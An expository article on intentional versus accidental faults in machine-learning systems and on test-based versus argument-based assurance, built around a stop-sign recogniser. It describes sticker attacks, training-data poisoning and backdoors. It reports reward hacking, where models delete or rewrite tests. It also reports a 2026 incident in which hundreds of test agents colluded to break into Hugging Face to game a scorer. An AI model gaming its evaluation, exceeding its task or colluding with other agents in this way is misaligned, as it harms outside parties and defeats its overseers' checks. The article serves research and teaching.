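# Intentional and Non-Intentional Faults in Machine-Learning Systems, and How Tests and Arguments Assure Against Each

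## Faults, failures and two ways of gaining confidence

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A fault in a machine-learning system is intentional if an adversary introduced or triggered it to make the system misbehave. It is non-intentional, or accidental, if no adversary was involved, as when a programmer makes a mistake or the weather changes. People who depend on these systems want grounds for trusting them, and grounds that are good enough for accidental faults may offer little assurance against intentional ones.

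Two groups of engineers have worked on faults and failures, mostly separately. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how specialists in dependability (the study of systems that people can justifiably trust) came to see that non-malicious faults were only part of their problem. Security specialists, who had concentrated on keeping information confidential, came to give more weight to keeping systems intact and available. The paper offers both groups a shared vocabulary.

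A car that reads road signs is a convenient example because an accident and an attack can affect the same part of it. Such cars are common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found sign-reading cameras at at least thirteen. Suppose that the camera feeds a recogniser, a piece of software that finds stop signs in each picture, and that the recogniser passes its findings to the driving software, which brakes. Snow may cover the sign, or somebody may put stickers on it to fool the recogniser.

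### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues base their definitions on the service a system delivers to its user, which may be a person or another machine. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and with that wording they concede that somebody has to decide, often afterwards, how far back to trace the cause.

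A fault may lie inside the system or come from outside. An external fault can cause an error only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. Internal faults can lie dormant until some input activates them. The chain from fault to failure then repeats from one component to the next. When the first component fails, the second receives wrong service, which is an external fault for the second component.

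Snow sticks to the stop sign, which is an external fault with no adversary behind it. The recogniser has a vulnerability, because it learned to find stop signs largely by their outline and its training data contained little snow. Software of this kind gives each candidate object a confidence score, and the error is that the stop sign's score drops below the level at which the software reports a find. The recogniser then sends the driving software a list of objects that omits the stop sign. This is a failure of the recogniser and a fault for the driving software, which now has a wrong record of the junction. The car does not brake, which is a failure of the whole system.

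Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, reproduced the first part of this sequence on a computer. They trained YOLOv7, a popular object detector, on photographs of road signs and then laid snow-like patches over a stop sign. The detector's confidence fell as the patches covered more of the sign. It missed the sign when snow hid the upper part of the octagon, even when relatively little of the whole sign was covered, but not when the same amount of snow lay along the bottom. The paper is a small preprint that tested one model with simulated snow, and its conclusion that the detector is robust to snow-covered signs is hard to reconcile with its own graph.

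Stickers that someone puts on a sign to fool the system are, like snow, an external fault, but a malicious one, which security engineers call an attack. The vulnerability is of the same kind, a learned dependence on features that a small patch can disturb. The error may be a missed detection, as with snow, or a wrong label. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists Robust Physical Perturbations among the classical attacks, and this attack can cause a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign. After the error, the chain is the same as in the snow example.

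*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports tests on Street View pictures of real signs, with stickers added virtually. In these tests, one plain black or white sticker in the right spot could make a research classifier choose a wrong label with confidence as high as 90%. A white patch on a stop sign could therefore be an intentional or a non-intentional fault, depending on how it got there. Snow settles regardless of what the detector relies on, and an engineer can estimate how often it will hide the top of a sign in a given climate. An attacker who has read Riya and colleagues, however, would try covering the top first.

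An error does not always become a failure. Spare capacity elsewhere in the system may compensate for it, or the system may overwrite the wrong value before using it. Wang and colleagues saw this when they tested published sticker attacks on stop signs and 25 mph signs against four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, car and the stand-in model used to design the stickers, 28 had no effect, although some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

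Wang and colleagues suspect that a memory in the cars explains much of the gap. Once a car with this memory has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past. A sticker meant to hide a stop sign therefore has to work every time the recogniser might detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. As a rough illustration, suppose the car takes ten independent looks on its approach. A sticker that fools the recogniser nine times in ten would keep the sign hidden on about 35% of approaches, and a fake sign that fools it one time in ten would succeed on about 65%. Real figures will differ because successive camera frames are not independent. Error rates from tests of the recogniser can nevertheless be very different from failure rates in tests of the car. Some attacks with success rates of 50% to 90% on the older measures fell to 6.6% or less once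 Wang and colleagues allowed for the memory.

Documents define "fault" and "failure" differently. The current international vocabulary standard for assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines a failure as a loss of the ability to perform as required and a fault as the resulting inability, so failure comes before fault. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) keeps the older order for AI, in which a fault causes a failure.

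### A specification made of examples

Developers train a recogniser on photographs in which people have marked and named the signs, rather than writing down what a stop sign looks like. A training program runs the model over these photographs many times and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its answers move closer to the marks. The developers hold back some photographs for testing. Riya and colleagues trained a model on European photographs with four classes of object, going through the training pictures sixty times. The model found all nine stop signs in their test pictures. It also identified a red octagon with the letters KFC in place of STOP as a stop sign, with more than 80% confidence. A green octagon with the word STOP got a similar score. Apparently nothing in the training pictures had forced the model to take account of the lettering.

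A learned component can fail in a case that no written rule covers. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that this troubles safety engineers because ISO 26262, the safety standard for automotive electronics and software, assumes that a component has complete safety requirements against which they can check each step of the design. For a task such as recognising a pedestrian, rules capture the category only partly, and examples have to supply the rest. A training set is a poor replacement for a specification, because it covers only its own members, while a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) adds that even a representative training set may contain too few dangerous cases, since these are often rare, and concludes that engineers must expect a learned component to fail occasionally.

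Developers often like to leave a machine-learning model's requirements implicit in the data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for arguing that a learned component is safe, acknowledges this appeal but says developers still need concrete requirements to build and test against for rare events such as safety incidents. Bensalem et al. (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that engineers can achieve ultra-high reliability in ordinary software and hardware because they have specifications, and that machine-learning models are unlikely to reach it without them.

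A missing specification also makes it harder to say what counts as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system obeys its specification but the specification did not describe what the system was for. They accept that such cases call for judgement and may end in dispute. Nearly every surprising output from a learned recogniser is a case of this kind. For example, anyone who calls the KFC octagon a mistake is relying on common knowledge about stop signs rather than a specification.

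### Assurance, by evaluation and by argument

ISO/IEC/IEEE defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim is or will be true. The claim must be specific enough that it could turn out false. A hypothetical example is that this version of the car, in daylight and with snow over no more than a fifth of the sign, drives through fewer than one stop sign in a million. This claim includes a property, a limit and the conditions under which they hold, whereas "the recogniser is safe" is too vague to qualify. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to act) as an example of what "rarely" might mean in such a claim. For critical systems under computer control, they put the usual target below one in a billion.

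In evaluation-based assurance, confidence comes mainly from observing how the system behaves in tests. *CURE-TSR* (2017), a benchmark for traffic-sign recognition, measures how accuracy declines as snow, blur, darkness and other disturbances in the pictures become more severe. Such tests can reveal problems that someone reasoning only about bad weather might overlook. The most harmful disturbance was codec error, a corruption of the picture data, which lowered the accuracy of every baseline method by at least 30% even at its mildest level.

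Argument-based assurance gains confidence mainly from reasons why the design must satisfy the claim. The reasoning may be a mathematical proof, but more often engineers write an assurance case, a document that others can audit. They divide the main claim into smaller claims, explain why these together are enough to establish it, and support each with evidence such as test results, inspections, simulations or audits. For the car, the smaller claims might be that the recogniser usually detects a stop sign from far enough away, that a stored map of junctions covers most of the signs it misses, and that the car slows down whenever camera and map disagree. Engineers call the document a safety case when the main claim is about harm, and a security case when it is about attack.

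ISO/IEC/IEEE ask that the argument be sound, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises and that the premises are true. The second condition is harder to meet. If an argument about a car relies on a map that is two years out of date, its top-level claim is unsupported even if the reasoning is flawless.

The two approaches depend on each other. Every argument needs evidence, and a test result means little without an argument connecting it to the claim. Using the result of nine stop signs out of nine to predict performance on the road requires arguing that the test photographs resemble what the camera will capture there, and that nine is enough. Nine is not enough, because a recogniser that misses one sign in ten would pass such a test about 39% of the time. Most real assurance mixes the two approaches, so "evaluation-based" and "argument-based" describe which one it mainly relies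 on.

Machine learning makes both ways of gaining confidence harder. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone cannot support very high confidence. The usual remedy is to understand thoroughly how the system works inside, but they say this is out of reach for learned components because developers arrive at their behaviour by experiment. They prefer to trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that check it. This is difficult in a car, because a checker must perceive the road to detect a missed stop sign, and perception is the task the learned part was meant to do.

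Faults can be intentional or non-intentional, and assurance can come from tests or arguments. This gives four combinations, each with a method that engineers could apply to the stop-sign recogniser.

| | Mainly evaluation | Mainly argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** (snow on the sign) | Measure accuracy on pictures with graded snow, blur and darkness, as in *CURE-TSR* | Write a safety case for the recogniser, following *AMLAS* |
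| **Attack** (stickers on the sign) | Try printed stickers on signs in front of production cars, as Wang and colleagues did | Write a security case that sets out which kinds of tampering the design withstands, and why |

The four combinations of fault type and assurance method are not equally common in practice. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly reported in 2011 that safety cases were an established part of safety engineering, while security engineers had made little use of assurance cases. By 2020, Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato found in *Security Assurance Cases* that security cases were gaining significant traction after the success of safety cases, though they still described the approach as emerging.

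## What makes a fault intentional

Whether a fault is intentional can depend on whether "intentional" describes the act or the harm. For example, an engineer might shrink camera images so that a stop-sign recogniser runs fast enough, which causes the car to miss distant signs. The engineer meant to shrink the images, so the fault is intentional if the word describes the act. It is non-intentional if the word describes the harm, because neither the engineer nor an adversary wanted the system to misbehave.

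Avižienis and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by classifying the aim and the act separately. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two classes. The examples here apply their scheme to the car.

| Viewpoint | Two classes | Example of each |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Development / operation | A mislabelled training picture / snow on the sign |
| Boundary | Internal / external | A learned dependence on the sign's outline / a sticker on the sign |
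| Cause | Natural / human-made | Snow / a sticker |
| Dimension | Hardware / software | A cracked lens / a bug in the code that resizes pictures |
| Objective | Malicious / non-malicious | Training pictures that an attacker has mislabelled / training pictures that a tired worker has mislabelled |
| Intent | Deliberate / non-deliberate | Shrinking the pictures to gain speed / clicking on the wrong label |
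| Capability | Accident / incompetence | A rare slip by a trained worker / a test on the training pictures by a team that knows no better |
| Persistence | Permanent / transient | The resizing bug / glare from a low sun |

Eight choices between two classes give 256 conceivable combinations, but many make no sense. Natural faults, such as those caused by snow, have no objective, intent or capability, and Avižienis and colleagues do not apply intent or capability to malicious faults either. These two restrictions reduce the total to 96. Other combinations are unlikely in practice. In this scheme, for example, natural faults affect only hardware, and faults that arise from a system's interaction with its surroundings are always external. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations and leave room for more.

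Five of the 31 fault categories are natural and six are malicious. The other twenty are human-made without malice, and consist of ten kinds of mistake and ten kinds of bad decision. These counts don't measure how often each kind of fault occurs.

### Objective, intent and capability

The objective is malicious if somebody introduces the fault to cause harm while the system is in use. An attacker might add pictures of stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs to the training data. A tired worker could mislabel the same pictures in the same way. The two training sets would then be identical, and only the history of the labels would show which fault was malicious.

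Human-made faults without malice are either non-deliberate or deliberate. A non-deliberate fault is a mistake, an unintended action that the person is unaware of, such as clicking the wrong label. A deliberate fault is an intended action that results from a bad decision. Avižienis and colleagues trace most deliberate development faults to trade-offs that developers make to keep performance acceptable, make the system easier to use or save money. Shrinking the pictures is one such trade-off. Operators also commit deliberate faults, for instance by breaking a procedure without realising what damage may follow. People often recognise such decisions as faults only after the system has failed.

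Capability was new in the 2004 paper. Avižienis and colleagues argue that some very harmful mistakes and bad decisions come from people who lack the professional competence for the job. Engineers had usually regarded these as accidents if nobody meant harm. A team commits an incompetence fault if it tests its recogniser on the pictures it trained on because nobody there knows that this inflates the score, whereas a skilled worker who mislabels one picture in ten thousand has made an accidental one. The distinction applies to both mistakes and decisions, and it may take a board of inquiry or a court to draw it. Organisations can be incompetent too. The paper's example is AAS, a project to replace the ageing air traffic control systems of the United States. The project failed in development and wasted $1.5 billion.

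The paper does not classify malicious faults by intent or capability "because of the objective". It doesn't explain further, but the reasoning can be inferred. Anyone who introduces a fault to cause harm does so deliberately, so intent doesn't distinguish one malicious fault from another. Capability separates bad luck from lack of skill when the harm was unwanted, so it doesn't apply when harm was the purpose. Attackers do differ in skill, but engineers record that in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change.

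Malicious faults are either malicious logic, which is harmful code such as a virus or a hidden trapdoor, or intrusion attempts. Intrusion attempts come from outside the system, although the intruder may be an administrator who exceeds their rights. They can also be physical, as in the paper's example of heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that break its security.

An attack usually involves more than one fault, and some of them may not be malicious. Avižienis and colleagues describe an attacker who runs a script against a program that fails to check the length of its input. Running the script is a malicious fault. The vulnerability is the missing check, which is typically a programmer's mistake. It could also be deliberate, if the developers left it out to save money, or malicious, if one of them planted the vulnerability. Calling the resulting failure intentional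 therefore describes what triggered it, but not how the weakness arose. When an attacker triggers a failure by putting stickers on a stop sign, the developers have usually introduced the weakness by accident.

### How malice entered the taxonomy

The scheme grew out of work on fault tolerance, the design of computers that keep working when parts of them fail. Two professional bodies set up a joint committee on terminology in 1980, and a first synthesis followed in 1985. The group added security to the qualities of a dependable system, and "intentional malicious faults" to the classes of fault, only in its 1992 book, *Dependability: Basic Concepts and Terminology*.

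The group next added intentional non-malicious faults, together with an analysis of inadequate specifications. Avižienis and colleagues do not date this addition, but they place it before the round of revision that began in 1995. Intentional faults now included both malicious and non-malicious ones. The 2004 paper calls the non-malicious class "deliberate", which is less confusing. An "intentional fault" in a text from the mid-1990s may be a bad compromise that an engineer made without malice, so readers of the older literature should still check which meaning the term has.

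### Failures with and without an adversary

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint effort by Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, lists attacks and accidents together for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. It reports that more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning appeared in two years. It sorts failures into two classes, whereas the older taxonomy has 31. A failure is intentional if an active adversary causes it by trying to subvert the system, whether to get a wrong answer, learn private training data or steal the algorithm. It is unintentional if the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

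| Class | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Perturbation attack | The attacker alters an input to get the desired answer |
| Intentional | Poisoning attack | The attacker contaminates the training data |
| Intentional | Model inversion | Careful queries recover private features behind the model |
| Intentional | Membership inference | Queries reveal whether a given record was in the training data |
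| Intentional | Model stealing | Queries let the attacker build a copy of the model |
| Intentional | Reprogramming | A crafted input makes the model do a different task |
| Intentional | Physical adversarial example | The attacker makes an object that fools the model |
| Intentional | Malicious provider recovering data | The supplier extracts a customer's training data |
| Intentional | Supply-chain attack | The attacker tampers with a model that others download |
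| Intentional | Backdoor | The supplier trains in a hidden response to a secret trigger |
| Intentional | Exploiting software dependencies | The attacker uses an ordinary bug in supporting software |
| Unintentional | Reward hacking | The system earns its stated reward in a way nobody wanted |
| Unintentional | Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal |
| Unintentional | Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in testing |
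| Unintentional | Natural adversarial example | The model misreads an input that nobody has altered |
| Unintentional | Common corruption | Noise, tilt, fog or blur defeats the model |
| Unintentional | Incomplete testing | Developers never test under realistic conditions |

Siva Kumar and colleagues use stop signs to illustrate both intentional and unintentional faults. As an example of a backdoor, which is intentional, they cite a classifier of American street signs that researchers trained to read a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign carried a special sticker. Such a model passes ordinary tests because the test pictures lack the trigger. When they discuss incomplete testing, which they class as unintentional, they repeat an argument that a sign knocked down by the wind is a more realistic danger than an attacker who alters one.

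The table also records whether each attack breaks the usual technical rules on access, and the first seven do not. An attacker needs only an ordinary account to poison a chatbot that learns from its conversations. Researchers copied one commercial credit-scoring model with 1,150 legitimate queries in less than ten minutes. Traditional computer security relies heavily on keeping out people without permission, which offers little protection when the harmful input comes from someone who is allowed to send it.

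The two definitions don't cover every failure. A recogniser that misses a blurred stop sign has given a wrong answer, which is hard to describe as formally correct, yet the paper lists common corruption as unintentional. "Formally correct" fits reward hacking much better, because the system does exactly what its stated reward specifies. Defining unintentional failures as those that no adversary caused would cover all six modes on the list, and the paper uses the class that way in practice. The list also mixes causes with failures, because incomplete testing is something developers do and may not lead to a failure.

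Microsoft later classified failures differently for AI agents, which are programs built around a generative model that observe their surroundings and act to reach a goal. In April 2025, its team of in-house attackers, the AI Red Team, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), which Microsoft presented as a continuation of the 2019 work. The taxonomy sorts failures by the kind of damage rather than by whether an adversary is present. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society, as when a built-in bias gives one group of users worse service. The taxonomy also separates "novel" failures, which occur only in agents, from "existing" ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

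| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 4 modes, such as loss of organisational knowledge | 6 modes, such as impersonation of an agent |
| **Existing** | 7 modes, such as hallucination (confident false output) | 10 modes, such as poisoning of an agent's memory |

Many security modes still describe attacks. Others, including "incorrect permissions" and "excessive agency", are weaknesses that a careless designer could introduce without any attacker. Bryan and colleagues also list misalignment, in which the agent pursues a purpose that neither its user nor its creator wanted, among the effects of failures. They say that it can result from an attack or, benignly, from flawed data or models. An analyst using the 2019 list would have had to determine the cause before classifying such an incident, while one using the 2025 scheme can start from the damage, which is often known sooner.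 However, an engineer can no longer tell from the heading "security" whether to expect an attacker.

The next revision, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), returns to adversaries, at least in its choice of new entries. Six of the seven categories it adds describe manipulation: tampering with tools that agents download, redirecting an agent's goal, false claims of identity between agents, instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen, misleading material planted early in a session, and abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools. The seventh is disclosure of how the agent works, which an agent may reveal to anyone who asks and which attackers then use. Because the additions came out of a year of attack exercises, which mostly find attacks, the share of manipulation among them is weak evidence of its share among failures in ordinary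 use.

### A checksum and a keyed code

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose using intent to separate AI safety from AI security as fields of research. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that the system stays confidential, intact and available. Under these definitions, misaligned objectives are a safety problem, while deliberate misuse by an attacker is a security problem. They propose these definitions because usage varies widely. For example, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes the prevention of malicious use in "safety".

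Their main example is message transmission. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum so that he can detect damage. The checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), is a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob receives a message *m′*, which may have been altered, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares it with *S*. If the two differ, he knows that something has changed.

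Suppose a toy checksum is the last digit of the sum of a message's digits. Alice's message is 417, whose digits add up to 12, so she sends 417 with the checksum 2. Noise changes the message to 467. Bob gets a total of 17 and a checksum of 7, which does not match the 2 he received, so he rejects the message. Real checksums are longer and catch far more errors. If noise scrambles a message completely, the chance that it still matches a 32-bit checksum is about one in four billion.

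Eve, an adversary on the same line, wants Bob to believe that the message is 917. She changes the first digit, applies the public rule, gets 7, and replaces Alice's checksum with her own. The altered message passes Bob's check. Eve can compute a longer checksum too, so she would succeed every time even against one that lets random damage through only once in four billion times.

Alice's remedy is a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only she and Bob know. Bob recomputes the code from the message and the key. Eve can still change the message, but without *k* she can only guess the matching code. With a good code of 128 bits, each guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. Bob must now assume, as he did not with the checksum, that the key has stayed secret and that nobody has found a shortcut for forging the code. The code also does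 not prevent Eve from deleting a message or sending an old one again.

For the same reason, a test with randomly placed snow patches is a poor guide to what an attacker with stickers can do. Alice's remedy does not work for road signs, because a stop sign has no secret to check and the recogniser has to accept every genuine sign on its appearance alone. Alice's protection against Eve also catches noise, but Lin and colleagues warn that machine learning can involve a trade-off. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks, may make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

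### Harm to the system and harm from the system

Lin and colleagues also describe an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it. They call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure. The crash fits their definition of a safety failure only if "unintended" means unintended by the developers, since the attacker may have wanted it. The label would fit more easily if the criterion were the direction in which the harm travels.

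Bloomfield and Rushby briefly note that, strictly speaking, security concerns the impact of the environment on the system, and dependability concerns the impact of the system on the environment. They treat the two together because their argument does not need the distinction. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for the two meanings of *anquan*, safety and security, credits them with the contrast but replaces "dependability" with "safety". In that version, safety requires that systems do not harm their environment, and security requires that threats in the environment do not harm the system.

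Under the direction criterion, one incident can belong to both fields. Stickers that corrupt the recogniser's output are a security matter, and the collision that follows is a safety matter. The theft of a model's weights belongs to security alone under either the direction or the intent criterion. Snow is a safety matter under the intent criterion, since it has no adversary behind it. But Bloomfield and Rushby's wording, read literally, puts the effect of snow on the recogniser under security, because the environment is acting on the system. The Chinese proposal reduces this difficulty by using the word "threats", but a threat in the usual security sense implies somebody who poses it, which brings intent back into the definition.

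The direction of harm determines whether the top claim of an assurance case should be about protecting people on the road or the system itself. Intent affects which evidence can support that claim. An engineer can work out a failure rate from the frequency of snow, but attacks have no stable frequency because the attacker can repeat whatever works. A claim that the car will not run over a pedestrian at a junction is a safety claim because it concerns harm to people, and it needs evidence about both intentional and non-intentional faults.

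### Counting intentional risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published classifications in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the 1,480 risks that the team could classify by cause, 35% were intentional and 35% were unintentional. For the other 30% or so, the source did not make the intention clear or described both kinds. These figures cover risks that people write about, and no comparable count of faults by intent exists.

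Unlike all the others here, their definition treats a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. The goal may belong to a person or an AI system, and it need not be malicious. Job losses would count as intentional if a company expected them when it replaced workers with software, even though there is no attacker. Deception might also count if an AI system deceives its users as a step towards some goal. This sense of intent is closer to the "deliberate" of Avižienis and colleagues than to their "malicious", so the 35% does not estimate the share of risks that involve an adversary.

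Three team members coded the risks. One reviewer classified each risk, discussing it with the others when necessary, and followed the source's wording while trying not to infer an intention that the source left out. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people code every risk would have reduced error, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would reach the same classifications. Each entry counts once, however likely or severe the risk, and a risk that ten documents describe can enter the database ten times. The equal shares measure how writers on AI divide their attention, and a car maker could not use them to decide how to split its test budget between snow and stickers.

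## Cases that the division handles badly

A photograph of a road sign may not show whether a white patch is snow or a sticker. Other failures are hard to classify even when investigators know exactly what happened. An analyst can compare six such cases under three criteria.

- **Malice:** whether somebody introduced or triggered the fault to cause harm.
- **Direction of harm:** whether the surroundings harm the system or the system harms its surroundings.
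- **Adaptation:** whether the source of the fault changes in response to the defence. Snow does not, but an attacker whose sticker fails can try another.

### Images and data with an uncertain history

Siva Kumar and colleagues class "natural adversarial examples", images that fool a model although no attacker has altered them, as unintentional. But elsewhere in the document they define an adversarial example as an input that a malicious entity sends solely to mislead the system, which rules out natural ones.

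Suppose a restaurant puts up a red octagon like the KFC sign that Riya and colleagues' model took for a stop sign. If a car brakes for it, the fault is accidental. Suppose instead that somebody who knows about this weakness hangs an identical sign beside a fast road to make cars brake. He has not altered an image, yet he wants the system to fail. Malice and adaptation both distinguish him from the restaurant, but an analyst can apply either criterion only after finding out who hung the sign and why. The direction of harm is the same in both cases, because the recogniser misreads the sign and the car then endangers people.

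Wrong training data raises the same difficulty. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8%, which changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A careless clerk could also get 8% of the records wrong, but would not pick the records that distort the model most.

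Random checks of the data also protect less well against an attacker, who can choose which labels to corrupt. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled pictures and inspects 1,000 of them at random. If 50 labels are wrong, the inspection has about a 60% chance of finding none of them, whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. Fifty accidental errors scattered over the whole set would probably do little damage, but an attacker could put all fifty on stop signs that carry one particular sticker, to train the model to misread signs with that sticker.

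### Users and developers who do not want harm

A curious user might spend an evening trying to make a chatbot explain how to pick a lock or make a poison, with no plan to do either. Lin and colleagues treat harmful output under ordinary, non-hostile use as a safety problem, and deliberate attempts to get past a model's filters as a security problem. Both descriptions partly fit this user, who isn't hostile but deliberately tries to get past the filters and adapts to each refusal by rewording the request. Any harm would be to people, rather than to the system, if somebody used the answer.

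A safety filter can usually judge a request only by its wording. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

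In the next case, the developer knows about a weakness and ships the system anyway. A car maker might learn that a cheap camera misses stop signs in low sun, and fit it to save money. The fault is not malicious, because nobody wanted a crash. It resembles the deliberate, non-malicious faults in the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, but developers in that scheme do not realise at the time that their decision is a fault, and this car maker did.

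In law, recklessness means disregarding a known risk, and it falls between malice and accident. None of the fault classifications in the previous section has a separate class for it.

The low sun does not adapt to the camera, and the car maker made the decision only once. But a developer under pressure may skimp where the acceptance test will not reveal it, which is a form of adaptation to the test.

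### A model that exploits its reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes those that earn a high score, called the reward, more likely. If the reward is for making a program pass its tests, a model may earn it by deleting the tests that fail. Siva Kumar and colleagues class this behavior, called reward hacking, as unintentional.

Training searches for weaknesses in the reward much as an attacker would, even though no adversary is present. If developers forbid a model to delete tests, further training may strengthen some other trick, such as rewriting the tests so that they always pass. A trained model can also try one method after another within a single task. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that instructing a model not to reward hack had a negligible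 effect.

The same article lists conditions that make such behaviour more likely to harm outsiders: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and the score does not count harm to others. The harm may then spread from a spoiled test result to another company's computers, which is the article's interpretation of the attack on Hugging Face.

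### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know which model the agents used, but it called their operator an attacker and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents ran on its models, which it had been testing for their ability to attack software. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) described the hack as inadvertent. OpenAI's August technical report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, called the models' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

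Early accounts assumed that the agents were trying to get the test answers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a law firm's commentary from 23 July, described stealing an answer key as the quickest way to a high score. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were looking for test materials and solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

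METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion in August. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had worked from a log of actions. They found that the agents already had a general method for producing the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

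About 700 agents took part. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but they joined because they expected it to help the shared effort to cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents. This finding about motive is provisional because METR left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and written reasoning is indirect evidence of why a model acts. It still rests on better evidence than the earlier accounts.

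Avižienis and colleagues define intruders as malicious entities, human or system, that try to exceed their authority. They also list access to confidential information among the goals of malicious faults. The agents fit both descriptions except for the malice. But in this taxonomy every malicious fault is human-made, and no human wanted this attack.

#### Whose intention counts

One possibility is that the intent was the agents' own. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that an agent can exceed its authorised scope without malicious intent, simply by pursuing its assigned goal. Evidence from METR suggests that the agents intended the break-in but did not seek to damage Hugging Face.

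The law generally requires human intention. Under British law, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone at OpenAI did, and sees a possible gap in the law where a company releases a dangerous system through recklessness or negligence. In the United States, corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains.

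*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether recklessness could be enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. It argues that a prosecutor could call it reckless to switch off a capable model's safeguards and test it with a connection to outside networks. However, the provision it relies on punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Somebody must therefore still have intended the access, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system is the intruder.

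The closest precedent may be the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. In 1991 an appeals court upheld its creator's conviction, although the program had spread without further direction from him. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the OpenAI incident differs, since the worm was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff set the agents a test.

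Another answer is that the managers' decisions count. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on how the models behaved and neglect how the company designed the tests risk building the company's defence for it. The plaintiffs in two lawsuits argue something similar. In September, an advocacy group argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI called that suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

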